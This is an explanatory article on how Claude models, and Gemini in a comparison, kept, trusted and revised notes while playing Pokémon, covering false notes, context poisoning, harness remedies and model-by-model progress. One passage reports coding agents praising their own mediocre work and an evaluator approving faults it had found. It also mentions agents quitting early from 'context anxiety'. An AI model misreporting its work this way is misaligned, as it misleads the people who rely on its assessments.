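The coloured tiles became more useful in Viridian Forest, after he told Claude to use them for a depth-first search. This standard programming method for searching a maze follows one path to its end, then goes back to the last junction and takes the next untried branch. Claude seemed to understand the instruction and made a credible attempt, but lost confidence and gave up just short of the exit.

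## What happened when the notes were wrong?

Claude believed for up to 43 hours that it had already crossed Mt. Moon. Because Claude had written this down, the belief lasted through as many as 360 context resets, at one reset every 30 steps.

### How a guess became a fact

Many false notes began with a misread screen. According to *Claude Plays Pokemon*, Claude often mistook its own character for someone else in the game. Hershey told Ars Technica, in the article quoted by Guild of Scientific Troubadours, that he suspected Claude's training data had few detailed descriptions of anything like a Game Boy screen. He thought Claude would do better with more realistic pictures.

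When Claude misreads a screenshot, the mistake does little harm while the screenshot is still in the prompt, because Claude can look again. But if Claude writes the mistake into its knowledge base and the harness then resets the context, the screenshot is gone and only the note remains. The note looks just like those Claude wrote after checking, so Claude treats it as fact, interprets new screens accordingly, and may write more notes that depend on it.

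Claude's notes can also include things it learned in training but hasn't seen in the game. In July 2026, Qingze Hu, a Pokémon fan, had a later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, play *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, using only screenshots and its own notes. Hu (2026) reports in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5 launch page* that the model wrote at turn 78 that it had to fetch Oak's Parcel from a shop in the next town. It didn't receive the parcel until turn 219. The note was correct, but after a reset the model couldn't have told from the wording whether it had seen this in the game or remembered it from a walkthrough.

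On the stream, a false note can look much like forgetting because Claude keeps searching the wrong place in both cases, but the two problems need different fixes.

| Fault | Example from Mt. Moon | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Claude never writes down a true fact | A ladder leads to a dead end | More notes, or automatic ones |
| Claude writes down a true fact but doesn't read it or act on it | The "confirmed" eastern barrier, which Claude kept testing | Notes that are easier to find, and more weight on them |
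| Claude writes down something false and trusts it | Mt. Moon is finished | A check against the game, and less weight on the notes |

Each repair makes another problem worse. If Claude writes more down, it forgets less, but more of its misreadings end up in the notes. If it trusts its notes more, it stops testing the eastern barrier, but it takes longer to give up the mistaken belief that it has left the cave.

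### The run that ended in Cerulean City

MrCheeze, commenting under Bradshaw's post, says that by the end of the first full public run, at 35,000 steps, the knowledge base consisted almost entirely of falsehoods about how far Claude had got and how it could get further. Claude kept searching the southern wall of Cerulean City for a way out.

Claude was looking in a sensible direction, since the next town, Vermilion City, lies to the south, but the route doesn't go through the wall. According to GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red is going as well as you think*, the player has to visit Bill, then go through a house and down a path on the right. GamesRadar watched Claude spend dozens of hours on this. When Claude finally got through the house, it jumped down a ledge and landed back in the city. The article doesn't make clear which run this was.

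Bradshaw gives a different reason for the failure. He says Claude never worked out that it needed to talk to Bill, and kept walking in circles and entering the same buildings. Both accounts could be right. If the notes said Claude had finished with everything north of the city, Claude had no reason to look for Bill there. Bradshaw also reports that the same run reached Vermilion City, which is harder to explain because a player normally has to visit Bill first. Claude may have returned to Cerulean and lost track of what it had done, but neither viewer says so.

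The search can't have lasted more than about 60 hours, since the whole run took roughly 140 and Mt. Moon took 78 of them. During the run, the stream's administrator said that "some runs just are cursed" and set up a poll on whether to start over. MrCheeze says viewers were also discussing the paper on Vending-Bench, a test of how long a model stays coherent. The paper suggests that agents often fall into "meltdown" loops and can't recover.

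Restarting removed the false notes, but it also erased Claude's two badges and the rest of its progress in the game. A milder option would have been to wipe the knowledge base and keep the game. The state text would still have given Claude its location, badges, team and items. Claude would also have lost any true notes, but MrCheeze's description suggests that few were left. No viewer reports that Hershey tried this.

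### A game that had not frozen

Hu came across a clearer case while building his harness, in an early run that used a small model on his own computer instead of Claude. The model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes, then relied on that note over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu gave up on the run. A turn, or step, in his harness is one screenshot and one decision.

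Hu doesn't say what had stopped the character from moving. His later instructions to the model list the usual causes as a wall, a menu it hasn't noticed, or a wrong assumption. With a menu open, the direction buttons move the cursor, not the character. A model that misses the menu could press all four directions, correctly observe that the character didn't move, and still draw the wrong conclusion.

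This note was especially hard to get rid of because it discouraged Claude from trying to walk, the one test that would have refuted it. If a model with such a note tries once anyway and happens to hit a wall, it takes this as confirmation that it can't move. Claude's false note about the Pokémon Center in Cerulean was much less dangerous, because Claude followed it to the door and found that it was wrong.

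### How long a false note lasts

Suppose a false note has the same probability *p* of being corrected in each context, meaning the stretch of play between two resets. Let *L* be the average number of contexts the note lasts. It lasts at least one, and with probability 1 − *p* it survives into the next, where it again lasts *L* contexts on average. So *L* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*L*, which gives *L* = 1/*p*.

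The following values are invented. If *p* is the chance that a false note is corrected in any one context, a note lasts two contexts on average with *p* = 0.5 and 100 with *p* = 0.01. At 30 steps per context and 250 steps an hour, those averages are about a quarter of an hour and 12 hours. With *p* = 0.01, about 13 percent of false notes would still be there after a full day.

The same probability, *p*, determines how many false notes accumulate. Suppose Claude writes one new false note every ten contexts, which is another invented figure. The number of false notes then levels off at 0.1/*p*, where corrections keep pace with new errors. With *p* = 0.5 that is 0.2 false notes, so the knowledge base is usually clean. With *p* = 0.01 it is ten, even though Claude misreads the screen just as often.

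Hu's harness reset the context every 20 turns. If the early run used the same interval, the note about movement lasted through about 90 contexts. A note with *p* = 0.5 would almost never survive that long, while one with *p* = 0.01 would survive about 40 percent of the time. But this was one run with a weak model, and Hu mentions it because it went so badly, so we can't infer much from it about how long false notes usually last.

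In practice, *p* also varies from note to note. It is high for a note that soon leads to a visible failure, like the one about the door in Cerulean, and low for one that keeps the model away from evidence that the note is wrong.

### Context poisoning in Gemini's run

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same trouble in *Pokémon Blue*, with a different harness built by Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google who also ran the stream. *Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report on the model (Comanici, Bieber, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), calls the problem "context poisoning." False information about the game state gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, and can take a very long time to undo. The model then fixates on impossible or irrelevant goals.

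In one example, Gemini plans to enter a house and come out again in the hope that a guard blocking the entrance will have moved. The report also attributes the strategy of deliberately blacking out, which Claude used in Mt. Moon, to context poisoning. So the problem wasn't specific to Claude or to Hershey's harness.

Zhang's harness gave Gemini some protection that Claude lacked. It recorded every tile the player had explored and counted the visits, so the map didn't depend on the model's notes. It also waited 100 turns before replacing the history with a summary, more than three times as long as Claude's harness did. Gemini still got stuck on false beliefs because it wrote its own goals and summaries, and the map couldn't correct mistakes about things like whether a guard wanted something.

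Some of Gemini's false beliefs came from its training. In *Blue*, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, he wants an item called the Tea, which doesn't exist in *Blue*. Comanici and colleagues report that Gemini spent "many, many hours" trying to find the Tea or give it to the guard. Looking at the screen more carefully wouldn't have helped much, since failing to find an item doesn't prove that it isn't in the game.

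The report gives neither the number of these episodes nor their typical length, but it points to repetition as part of the problem. The simple model above shows why. Suppose a false belief appears in four places, as the imaginary Pokémon Center did in Claude's notes, and Claude restores it from any copy that remains. To remove the belief, Claude has to correct all four copies in the same context. If it catches each copy independently with a probability of 0.5, again an invented number, it succeeds one time in 16. The belief then lasts 16 contexts on average, compared with two if there were only one copy.

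### What the remedies cost

Both Hershey and Zhang used a second model as a reviewer. Zhang's was another copy of Gemini, which commented every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations. This adds only about 4 percent more model calls, which matters less than the harm the reviewer can do when it is wrong. Comanici and colleagues blame some of Gemini's fixations on the reviewer, and Claude's critic had agreed that Mt. Moon was finished. Gemini's reviewer saw the same context as the player, including any false information in it. A reviewer can still notice repetition, as Claude's critic apparently did in Mt. Moon. Hershey later removed the critic, according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, but nobody has compared the same model with and without one.

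After the run with the supposedly frozen game, Hu added a rule to his instructions that the model should treat its notes as its "own past guesses, not ground truth." If the model reads in them that the game is frozen, it should reread the screen and take one concrete action. This is a good rule for that mistake because pressing a button takes only one turn. Fable 5 then played 2,000 turns under the rule without a similar breakdown. But it is a far stronger model than the one that failed, so it might have managed without the rule.

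Doubting the notes can waste steps when they are right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasted many steps doubting a correct note about the eastern barrier. Hu later saw Fable 5 retest walls it should have remembered, though he doesn't blame the rule for this. Hu also tells the model to trust the screen over what it remembers about Pokémon, which works only if the model reads the screen well. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trusted the screen over its notes in the same way, it could have replaced a correct note with a misreading.

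A related remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it knows from training. Zhang did this in Gemini's second run, and Comanici and colleagues think it at least partly worked, since Gemini avoided several mix-ups with other games. They also suspect that it hurt Gemini in a few critical places where that knowledge would have been useful. Hu's later experiment suggests how much the knowledge helps. In *The Brave Wanderer*, he had Fable 5 play an altered version of the game that no walkthrough in its training data covered. In 2,000 actions, it made as much progress as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in ordinary *FireRed*. The comparison is rough because the games differ in other ways too. An instruction also can't remove the knowledge. Hu had already forbidden Fable 5 to rely on it when the model wrote down Oak's Parcel.

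Dating each entry would help expose notes that have gone out of date, such as a Pokémon's health or a plan for a town the player has left, while using few tokens. If each date were a five-token step number, dating 200 lines would use 1,000 tokens, an eighth of Claude's original knowledge base. The published accounts of Claude's and Gemini's harnesses contain no mention of anyone trying this. Dates wouldn't expose notes that were false from the start. To catch those, Claude would have to record how it knew something, for example whether it had walked through a door or only seen a building that looked right.

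Deleting old notes removes errors and saves space, but the model chooses what to delete based on beliefs that may also be wrong. Claude deleted its route through Mt. Moon because it thought it had finished there, and Opus 4.6 later deleted a valuable note about what a switch looked like. Hu's harness makes the model rewrite all its notes at every update and decide each time what to keep. A useful rule about ledges survived dozens of resets in Fable 5's notes, but a false note can survive the same way if the model keeps copying it.

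People can correct the notes too. A commenter under *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* says he does this when programming with Opus 4.5. The model writes many note files, he reads them and makes small corrections, and the model carries on. Bradshaw's friend guessed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have got ten times as far with a little human guidance once an hour. Someone who knew the game could have corrected the note about Mt. Moon in a minute. But a person would have to keep checking the notes throughout the run, and the run would no longer show how Claude copes on its own.

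## How did note-taking change from one model to the next?

Later Claude models were better at choosing what to write down, and they seem to have used their notes more, but they improved less at revising them. Opus 4.6, which kept the tidiest files on record, once discarded a note it badly needed.

The evidence for this is thin, consisting of a few notes that Anthropic chose as examples and the impressions of a handful of viewers. Nobody has published a model's complete notes from the stream or counted how often a model used them.

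| Model | What is on record about its notes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One note and a count of its files | Anthropic, from a run before the stream opened |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One entry in full and a few phrases | Viewers of the stream |
| Claude Opus 4 | Part of a guide and a tally of battles | Anthropic, from tests before the public run |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | Nothing specific | |
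| Claude Opus 4.5 | Descriptions of how it used them | Viewers of the stream |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Four lines, a count of its files and some descriptions | Anthropic and viewers |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Descriptions of how it used them | Viewers of the stream |

### Two memory folders after 14,000 steps

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), an article for developers, compares what two models had written after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Each could save text files in a memory folder and read them later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had 10 files, sorted into directories, and had earned three gym badges.

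According to Anthropic, 3.5 Sonnet used its memory as a transcript of what characters in the game said, whether or not it mattered. Two of its files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. The note that Anthropic prints uses 52 words to record that Caterpie and Weedle are both caterpillars, that only Weedle is poisonous, that this is crucial for future battles, and that a poisoned Pokémon should go to a Pokémon Center.

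All of this is true, but hardly any of it was worth storing. A note is useful if it holds something Claude can't get from its training or from the screen, and Claude already knew which Pokémon are poisonous. Calling the information crucial helps only if Claude uses the word sparingly enough to tell which notes to read first. The near-duplicate also creates extra work, because Claude has to keep the two files consistent.

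The note from Opus 4.6 comes from a file named "learnings," which the model distilled from its own failures. It is about as long, at 56 words, but contains four separate lessons:

- Bellsprout puts its opponent to sleep and then traps it with a move called Wrap, so Claude should knock it out quickly with Bite.
- The bag holds 20 items, so Claude should throw away spare TMs, items that teach a Pokémon a move, before entering a dungeon.
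- In mazes with spinning floor tiles, the row where the player enters affects where he ends up, so Claude should try every entrance and combine the routes.
- On the first basement floor, the wall in row 16 is solid from column 9 to column 28. Claude recorded this at step 14,557.

Three of these lines give instructions for situations that will come up again. The one about mazes is especially useful because Claude turned failed attempts in one place into a method it can try elsewhere. The bag limit is more like the caterpillar note. Claude introduced it with "Gen 1," the fans' name for the first generation of Pokémon games, so Claude was probably drawing on its training.

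Opus 4.6's line about the wall resembles 3.7 Sonnet's note about the eastern barrier in Mt. Moon. In both, Claude wrote in capitals that it had confirmed there was no way through. But Opus 4.6 also recorded which twenty tiles it meant and when it wrote the line. After a reset, it could tell that column 29 was still worth trying and how old the finding was. It didn't record how it had tested the tiles, so it would still have had to trust the result.

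Anthropic doesn't say whether either run was public. The 3.5 Sonnet run can't have been, because the stream opened with 3.7 Sonnet. It probably came from Hershey's private tests, and Anthropic thanks him at the end of the article. The Opus 4.6 run could be the one on the stream. The streamed model reached Victory Road after about 30,000 steps, which is consistent with having three badges and being in a maze of spinning tiles at 14,000 steps.

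Anthropic also doesn't say whether the two models used the same harness. A commenter under *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* mentions that earlier versions limited the memory files to help prevent mistakes. If Opus 4.6 had such a limit, its ten files may reflect the software as much as the model's judgement.

Instructions can shape notes too. Hu's harness gave Fable 5 a blank page for its notes, and he at first credited the model with inventing their four headings: team, items, milestone and critical. But his instructions had suggested that it track its location, objective, team and key learnings. Hu concedes in *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* that this rule was "still doing design work on the model's behalf," and he changed it. Anthropic's article doesn't include Opus 4.6's instructions, so the "learnings" file may not have been the model's own idea.

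The difference in badges doesn't measure how good the notes were either, because the early models saw the screen so poorly that 3.5 Sonnet might have stayed in the second town even with perfect notes.

### Opus 4's guide and its tally of battles

In May 2025, Anthropic had already used Pokémon to advertise Claude's note-taking. *Claude 4*, its launch announcement for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, claims that Opus 4 has far better memory than any earlier model if developers let it write files. The example is a "Navigation Guide" that Opus 4 created while playing, shown in a picture whose caption describes the notes as real.

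*Anthropic Debuts New Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus Models* quotes two pieces of advice from the guide: "If stuck, try OPPOSITE approach" and "Change Y-coordinate when horizontal movement fails." Both are general rules, so they still apply after Claude leaves a cave. The second would have been good advice for 3.7 Sonnet at the eastern barrier. But Claude can follow these rules only if it notices that it is stuck.

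In *Taking Claude to the Next Level*, Anthropic product manager Lisa Crowfoot showed developers another of Opus 4's files on launch day. The model was training its Pokémon and had counted 64 battles so far, which she estimated would take about 12 hours of continuous play. She said earlier models had also decided to train, but quickly lost track of the plan and started doing something else.

At 3.7 Sonnet's rate of one reset about every seven minutes, 12 hours of training would have included roughly a hundred resets. The state text gave the levels of Claude's Pokémon, so Claude didn't need the tally to see whether they were getting stronger. But after each reset, Claude could see from the file that it was supposed to be training, which the state text didn't show.

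Hershey described a similar case to developers the same day. To get Flash, an ability that lights up dark caves, Opus 4 had to catch ten kinds of Pokémon. It spent about 24 hours on this without getting distracted, went back to the man who gives out Flash, and then walked straight to the cave where it planned to use Flash.

Hershey started the public run during that talk, so these examples must come from earlier tests. Viewers who had read his description of the new harness reported that on the stream, Opus 4 instead had a single memory file, which it hadn't created itself. Hershey considered this much better than 3.7 Sonnet's collection of files.

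Opus 4 could keep to a plan for a whole day, but it won no more badges than 3.7 Sonnet. Keeping to a plan didn't help when the plan depended on finding a door or a tree it couldn't recognise.

### Using notes that already exist

Viewers found that 3.7 Sonnet took notes diligently but read them irregularly. They liked to speculate about whether it would read its notes on a given occasion, and which part it would read.

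In the first version of the harness, every prompt contained all the notes, so when Claude failed to act on a note, it must have received the text but not used it in its reasoning. In the later version, Claude might instead not have opened the right file. The two failures look much the same to someone watching the game.

A viewer who had followed the stream for much of the year found Opus 4.5 far better at using its notes. Once it had written down how to do something, it could usually do it again. It also referred to recent events and avoided obstacles it had just run into, so it often seemed to remember about the last 15 minutes.

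That is roughly 40 steps, since Opus 4.5 took about 160 an hour during the first part of its run. Nobody has published how often the harness reset the context at that time. If 40 steps fitted into one context, Claude could have done all this from the history still in its prompt, without using its notes. The viewer thought Opus 4.5 had improved at using both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had seemed to ignore everything but the last few messages, even when its context held much more.

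*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up*, by a different viewer, found that these judgements largely held up at 230,000 steps. But both viewers relied on the reasoning shown on the stream. A model that mentions its notes more often will appear to use them more, and a model can also follow a note without mentioning it. Distinguishing between mentioning a note and using it would require starting a model repeatedly from the same saved game, with and without that note. Nobody has published such a test of Claude on *Red*.

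Claude may not have improved steadily with each release. A commenter under Bradshaw's post reports that Sonnet 4.5 was doing worse on the stream than Opus 4.1, but doesn't explain why. The cause could have been worse notes, worse navigation or bad luck.

### Revising the notes

Opus 4.6 must have reviewed its experience to condense it into a file of lessons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet apparently did not do this with its caterpillar files, since it left them unmerged.

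But a model that condenses its notes also has to decide what to leave out. A commenter under *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that Opus 4.6 lost its description of a switch in Victory Road through "overzealous memory cleanups." The description had helped with later puzzles, but between puzzles a line about how a floor tile looked could easily have seemed unnecessary. The same habit of condensing notes that produced the useful file of lessons may therefore have led Claude to remove the note about the switch.

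Opus 4.5 later used its notes to find its way back to an item it had missed, but it also kept writing down mistakes in the Cinnabar Mansion. Correcting those notes would have been harder than shortening accurate ones, because the model would have had to doubt its own conclusions.

Anthropic ran into a similar problem with agents that write software. They tended to praise their own work when asked to assess it, even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre. Anthropic used a separate evaluator instead, but at first this was lenient too, and sometimes found a real fault and then talked itself into approving the work anyway. Anthropic made the evaluator more sceptical by revising its instructions several times, and found this much easier than making an agent criticise its own work.

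That evaluator could also click through the finished program to see whether it worked. Claude's critic in Pokémon apparently couldn't check the game that way, and Opus 4.7 had to find the errors in its notes without a critic.

### A test on web searches

Anthropic also compared how well its models worked from their own summaries on BrowseComp, a benchmark for agents that search the web. The models used compaction, which works much like the summaries in the Pokémon harness. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68 percent and Opus 4.6 reached 84 percent.

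The budget presumably determines how much more work a model can do after it runs out of space. If so, Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from the extra work. Anthropic takes the results as evidence that newer models are better at choosing what to remember. That would make sense, because Claude can repeat failed searches if its summary leaves them out. 3.7 Sonnet repeated its dead ends in Mt. Moon for this reason, and a larger budget would only have let it do so for longer.

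But the newer models may also be better at searching or at recognising the right answer. The harness also affects scores. In another comparison on BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 rose from 45.3 to 61.6 percent when Anthropic let it filter its tools' output before reading it. This makes it hard to treat the benchmark as a measure of memory alone.

Sonnet 4.5 did benefit from keeping files on BrowseComp-Plus, a related benchmark, where a memory folder raised its score from 60.4 to 67.2 percent. The model may have been worse at copying facts from one summary to the next than at saving them in files, but the two results come from different tests.

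Deleting old information can also help. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that automatically deleting old tool results improved performance by 29 percent in an internal search test. Adding a memory tool raised the improvement to 39 percent, so performance was about 8 percent higher than with deletion alone.

The three models ranked in the same order on BrowseComp as on the stream, where Sonnet 4.5 made the least progress and Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road much faster than Opus 4.5. This is weak evidence of a link with memory, because three models can be ordered in only six ways, so the match could be a coincidence, and newer models tend to be better at many things.

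The test also leaves out the main source of false notes in Pokémon, where Claude has to summarise screens it may have misread. Web pages are mostly text, which Claude reads far more reliably. The question also stays the same throughout the search, while facts in the game change when Claude opens a door or finishes an errand. The results make it plausible that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 lost less information at each reset, but they can't show how many steps this saved.

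A later experiment with the card game *Slay the Spire* separates memory from other abilities somewhat better. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that access to memory files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. This compares each model's performance with and without the files, so a model doesn't look better at using notes merely because it plays better. The ratio doesn't show how large the gains were, since gains of 3 points and 1 point would produce the same ratio as gains of 30 and 10.

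### What the models knew about their limits

3.7 Sonnet could walk into the same wall for hours with no sense of how long it had been trying, but Opus 4 apparently had some idea. The developer, replying to a viewer from the stream's account, wrote that Opus 4 kept track of things so much better that it became more distressed when it couldn't work something out. He said it would be "very aware" that it had spent 100 steps on a problem, and he had to do more to convince it that nothing was wrong.

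"Distressed" describes what the model wrote, which doesn't show whether it felt anything. But the remark suggests that Opus 4 could keep count for longer than 3.7 Sonnet. A hundred steps would have covered at least three contexts in the first harness. If the new harness reset as often, the count must have come from a summary, a note or the harness itself.

Knowing about a context limit can also hurt a model's work. A model may wrap up too early because it believes it is about to run out of context, a tendency Anthropic calls "context anxiety". In a coding agent that used Sonnet 4.5, this tendency was so strong that compaction wasn't enough to keep the model working well. Anthropic had to clear the context completely and start a fresh agent with a written handover.

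Sonnet 4.5 could track how many tokens it had left, a built-in feature that Anthropic had presented as a way to manage long tasks. This may have helped it anticipate the limit and hurry. Context anxiety could also help explain why its BrowseComp score stayed at 43 percent, because a model that stops early can't use a larger budget. Both explanations are guesses, since the coding agent and the search test were separate projects.

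The published accounts of the stream don't mention context anxiety, and Claude had less reason for it, at least in the first harness, which reset the context long before the window was full. Claude also had no product to hand in early. The closest equivalent would be declaring a cave finished too soon. 3.7 Sonnet did this in Mt. Moon, but it had mistaken which side of the mountain it was on.

Anthropic says in one account that the tendency had disappeared from the coding agent by Opus 4.5, and in another that it had largely disappeared. Anthropic then removed the full resets from that agent and let it work in one continuous session with automatic compaction.

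## Where did Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still lose their way?

Claude Opus 4.5 crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, while 3.7 Sonnet needed at least 18,000 for its first crossing. But Opus 4.5 later spent about 70 percent of its run in two buildings, Silph Co. and the Cinnabar Mansion. Opus 4.6 got through both quickly and then spent months in Victory Road.

Most of the step counts come from *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*. The details on Erika's Gym and the Team Rocket Hideout come from earlier notes by the same author, written two weeks into Opus 4.5's run. Each model played only one run, so a figure could reflect one odd decision as much as the model's ability.

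| Model | Obstacle | Steps | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Mt. Moon | About 1,000 | None on record |
| Opus 4.5 | Erika's Gym, first attempt | About 8,000 | Not seeing the tree, and searching in the wrong place |
| Opus 4.5 | Team Rocket Hideout | About 9,000 at one spot | Not seeing two arrows on the floor |
| Opus 4.5 | Silph Co. | Just over 50,000 | A false assumption about items |
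| Opus 4.5 | Safari Zone | About 8,000 | Passing over one item, which it fetched later |
| Opus 4.5 | Cinnabar Mansion | About 112,000 | Wrong notes about the switches |
| Opus 4.5 | Victory Road | Unsolved when the run stood at 230,000 | Not recognising the switches |
| Opus 4.6 | Everything before Victory Road | About 30,000 | Not recorded |
| Opus 4.6 | Victory Road | Months; no step count | Not recognising the switches, and deleting a useful note |

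Silph Co. and the Mansion together took about 162,000 of the 230,000 steps. The Mansion alone took about as many steps as *Hurtling through 2026* reports for Opus 4.7's entire winning game, though Opus 4.7 could do more in each step.

If Opus 4.5 kept up its early pace of about 160 steps an hour, it spent roughly 13 days in Silph Co. and 29 in the Mansion. The whole run lasted less than three months, although viewers described the Mansion as a "multi-month saga" in their account.

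### A tree and two arrows

Claude first got stuck for a long time at the tree in front of Erika's Gym. It knew it needed CUT, the move that removes such trees, but it walked around the top of the building looking for an open path, tried to go through the walls, and tried to use CUT on the roof. *on getting unstuck* also mentions the roof attempts and says they lasted four days. At the run's usual pace, 8,000 steps would take only about two days, so one of the two figures may be rough.

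Claude eventually gave up and went to the Team Rocket Hideout. More than 13,000 steps later, it came back and found the tree almost immediately. It then took a few more hours to notice the trees inside the gym, which block the way to Erika.

Claude could see the tree at least some of the time. Once, it walked past the tree while looking for an open path, then spotted it a few minutes later on the way back, when it was no longer looking for a path. The author suspected that the model filters out whatever seems irrelevant to its current goal, which would explain why better vision didn't help much here. Leaving the gym may have helped because later context resets removed the failed search from Claude's context, and new summaries no longer included the instruction to look for a gap in the wall. But Claude may also have approached from a different direction.

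In the Team Rocket Hideout, Claude lost about 9,000 steps at one spot. It knew its goal lay to the right, but the only way forward was over two arrow tiles on the left. Claude stood there dozens of times and seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five of those times. Close to its goal, it also mistook green boxes for arrow tiles and tried to step onto them, although it could usually tell the two apart elsewhere.

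Hershey had already made this part easier. The harness now labelled the arrow tiles as obstacles and waited for the character to stop sliding before it took a screenshot.

Claude did sometimes notice the arrows, and a good note about them might have ended the stall. Nobody has published its notes from that time, so it isn't clear whether Claude failed to record the arrows or recorded them and then ignored the note.

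Claude also saw things that weren't there. After hours of looking for the hideout's elevator, it announced, "I FOUND THE ELEVATOR!", but *on getting unstuck* explains that it was looking at some tables. Another time it mistook a grey wall for the elevator, even though it had seen the real one earlier. Claude was most likely to make this mistake when it badly needed to find something, which was also when a false entry in its notes could do the most damage.

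### The key on the floor of Silph Co.

The Card Key, which opens the locked doors in Silph Co., looks like a small ball on the floor. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Opus 4.5 was more convinced than any other Claude that items on the ground were worthless. The belief had some basis, since most items lying around in the game are optional and the bag has limited space, but it made Claude ignore the one item it needed. Claude often didn't notice the key, although the harness put a small text label on items and characters. When it did, it often mistook the key for an unimportant character.

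Claude spent about two weeks checking and rechecking floors in a building large enough that it lost track of where it had been. During the stall, another viewer complained that Claude would walk past items without picking them up. The viewer also said Claude could spend days looking for an entrance 30 tiles to the right without ever going more than 20 tiles that way.

Better records of the floors it had searched might not have helped Claude. If Claude walked past the key and wrongly noted that the floor contained nothing useful, it would have used even a careful list to rule out the right floor and search elsewhere.

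Suppose Claude had a 5 percent chance of picking up the key each time it passed. If it searched every floor once and trusted its list, it would miss the key 95 percent of the time. If it kept forgetting and coming back, its chance of having picked up the key would reach about 50 percent after 14 visits. Claude's poor memory lengthened the search, but while it held the false belief, forgetting also gave it more chances to pick up the key by accident.

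The stall seems to have ended when Claude, on one apparently random trip, decided to pick up the key. Many viewers had given up hope by then. The account calls the decision inexplicable.

Opus 4.5 may even have known which floor the key was on. According to the same account, later versions of Claude remembered from their training that there was a key on the fifth floor of Silph Co. The account calls it the Secret Key, but that key is in the Cinnabar Mansion, so it probably means the Card Key. It doesn't say whether Opus 4.5 was one of these versions. If it was, it still didn't connect the key with the ball on the ground.

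### A search that worked in the Safari Zone

Viewers had expected the Safari Zone to be a worse obstacle. The park limits a player's steps, and a player who runs out before finding what he needs has to start again from the entrance. A player who forgets each attempt could wander through the first few areas forever.

Opus 4.5 finished the park in about 8,000 steps, less than a sixth of the number it took in Silph Co. It searched exhaustively and with some discipline, and viewers credited its improved note-taking. Written notes work well in the park because its paths don't change. A note about a dead end stays true, and Claude could use what it had learned on one visit to go further on the next.

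Claude got Surf, the ability to cross water, through the search. A man in a hut gives Surf to the player, so Claude's belief about items on the ground didn't stop Claude from getting it.

But Claude left behind the Gold Teeth, which lay on the ground nearby. The player must trade them to the park's warden for Strength, the ability to push boulders, which is needed to get through Victory Road. Claude had mentioned Strength earlier and knew about the trade. It probably ignored the teeth for the same reason it ignored the Card Key, though the account doesn't say so directly.

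Claude corrected this mistake much later, after finishing the Cinnabar Mansion, when it realised it had to go back for the Gold Teeth. It followed its stored notes to reach them quickly. Another viewer thought that many earlier models would never have got past such a chain of requirements, where the player needs one item to get an ability that only matters several towns later.

The notes must have lasted for more than 112,000 steps, since the whole stall in the Mansion came between the two visits. If the harness had still reset the context every 30 steps, as it did for 3.7 Sonnet, there would have been over 3,700 resets in that time. Whatever the actual interval was, the original screenshots of the park were no longer in the context, and a summary would have had to repeat the route a great many times to preserve it.

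Claude knew from its training why it needed the Gold Teeth, but it could learn how far it had got in the Safari Zone and how to get back there only by exploring. It also kept its notes after getting Surf, when it could easily have thought it was finished with the Safari Zone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made that mistake in Mt. Moon and deleted its route.

This is the clearest success of long-term memory in the Opus 4.5 run. No step count survives for the return trip, so we can't tell how much time the notes saved. Claude also wouldn't have needed the trip if it had picked up the teeth on its first visit.

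### Switches in the Cinnabar Mansion

The same note-taking failed in the Cinnabar Mansion, where the player has to find the Secret Key that opens the seventh gym. Claude couldn't work out which switch controlled which barriers, and it kept writing down wrong answers.

To find out what a switch does, Claude had to go through several steps:

1. Look at a barrier and record whether it is open.
2. Walk to the switch and press it.
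3. Return to the barrier and see whether it has changed.
4. Write down the result, including the position of the switch.

The barrier and the switch can be far apart, so Claude often couldn't compare the two states on a single screen. After a context reset partway through, Claude needed a note to know what the barrier had looked like before and whether it had already pressed the switch.

Suppose Claude presses a switch that opens a barrier and writes, "This switch opens the barrier." Later it presses the switch again, and the barrier closes. The note was true when Claude wrote it, but if Claude now follows it without checking the switch, it may expect the barrier to be open. When it finds the barrier closed, it might conclude that a different switch controls it and add a second note that is false from the start. The viewers' account doesn't reproduce any of Claude's notes from the Mansion,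 so this is only one way such mistakes could have arisen.

A better note would record what the barrier did in each of the switch's two positions. Claude would also need to record the switch's current position and update it after every press. If it forgot a single update, the rest of the plan would be wrong.

Claude could write down a path through the Safari Zone once and use it again weeks later, but every time it pressed a switch in the Mansion, it changed the layout it was trying to record. Taking more careful notes couldn't solve this unless Claude also understood how the switches worked.

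Opus 4.5 had similar difficulty with a much simpler rule. After many battles, it still hadn't worked out that walking in front of a trainer starts a fight, and it treated these fights almost like random encounters. In both cases, Claude had to connect its actions with what happened next. It could store individual events in its notes without finding the rule behind them.

Claude eventually found the Secret Key. The viewers' account compares this to monkeys typing Shakespeare, because Claude seemed to succeed by trying things for long enough, not by understanding the building. The viewer who described the run at 230,000 steps more favourably concluded that persistence does wonders. Viewers had repeatedly declared the run hopeless and asked Hershey to intervene, but Claude then stumbled on the solution. Both descriptions fit, because the game has no time limit, so even a very inefficient search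 can succeed if Claude keeps going and doesn't permanently rule out the right answer.

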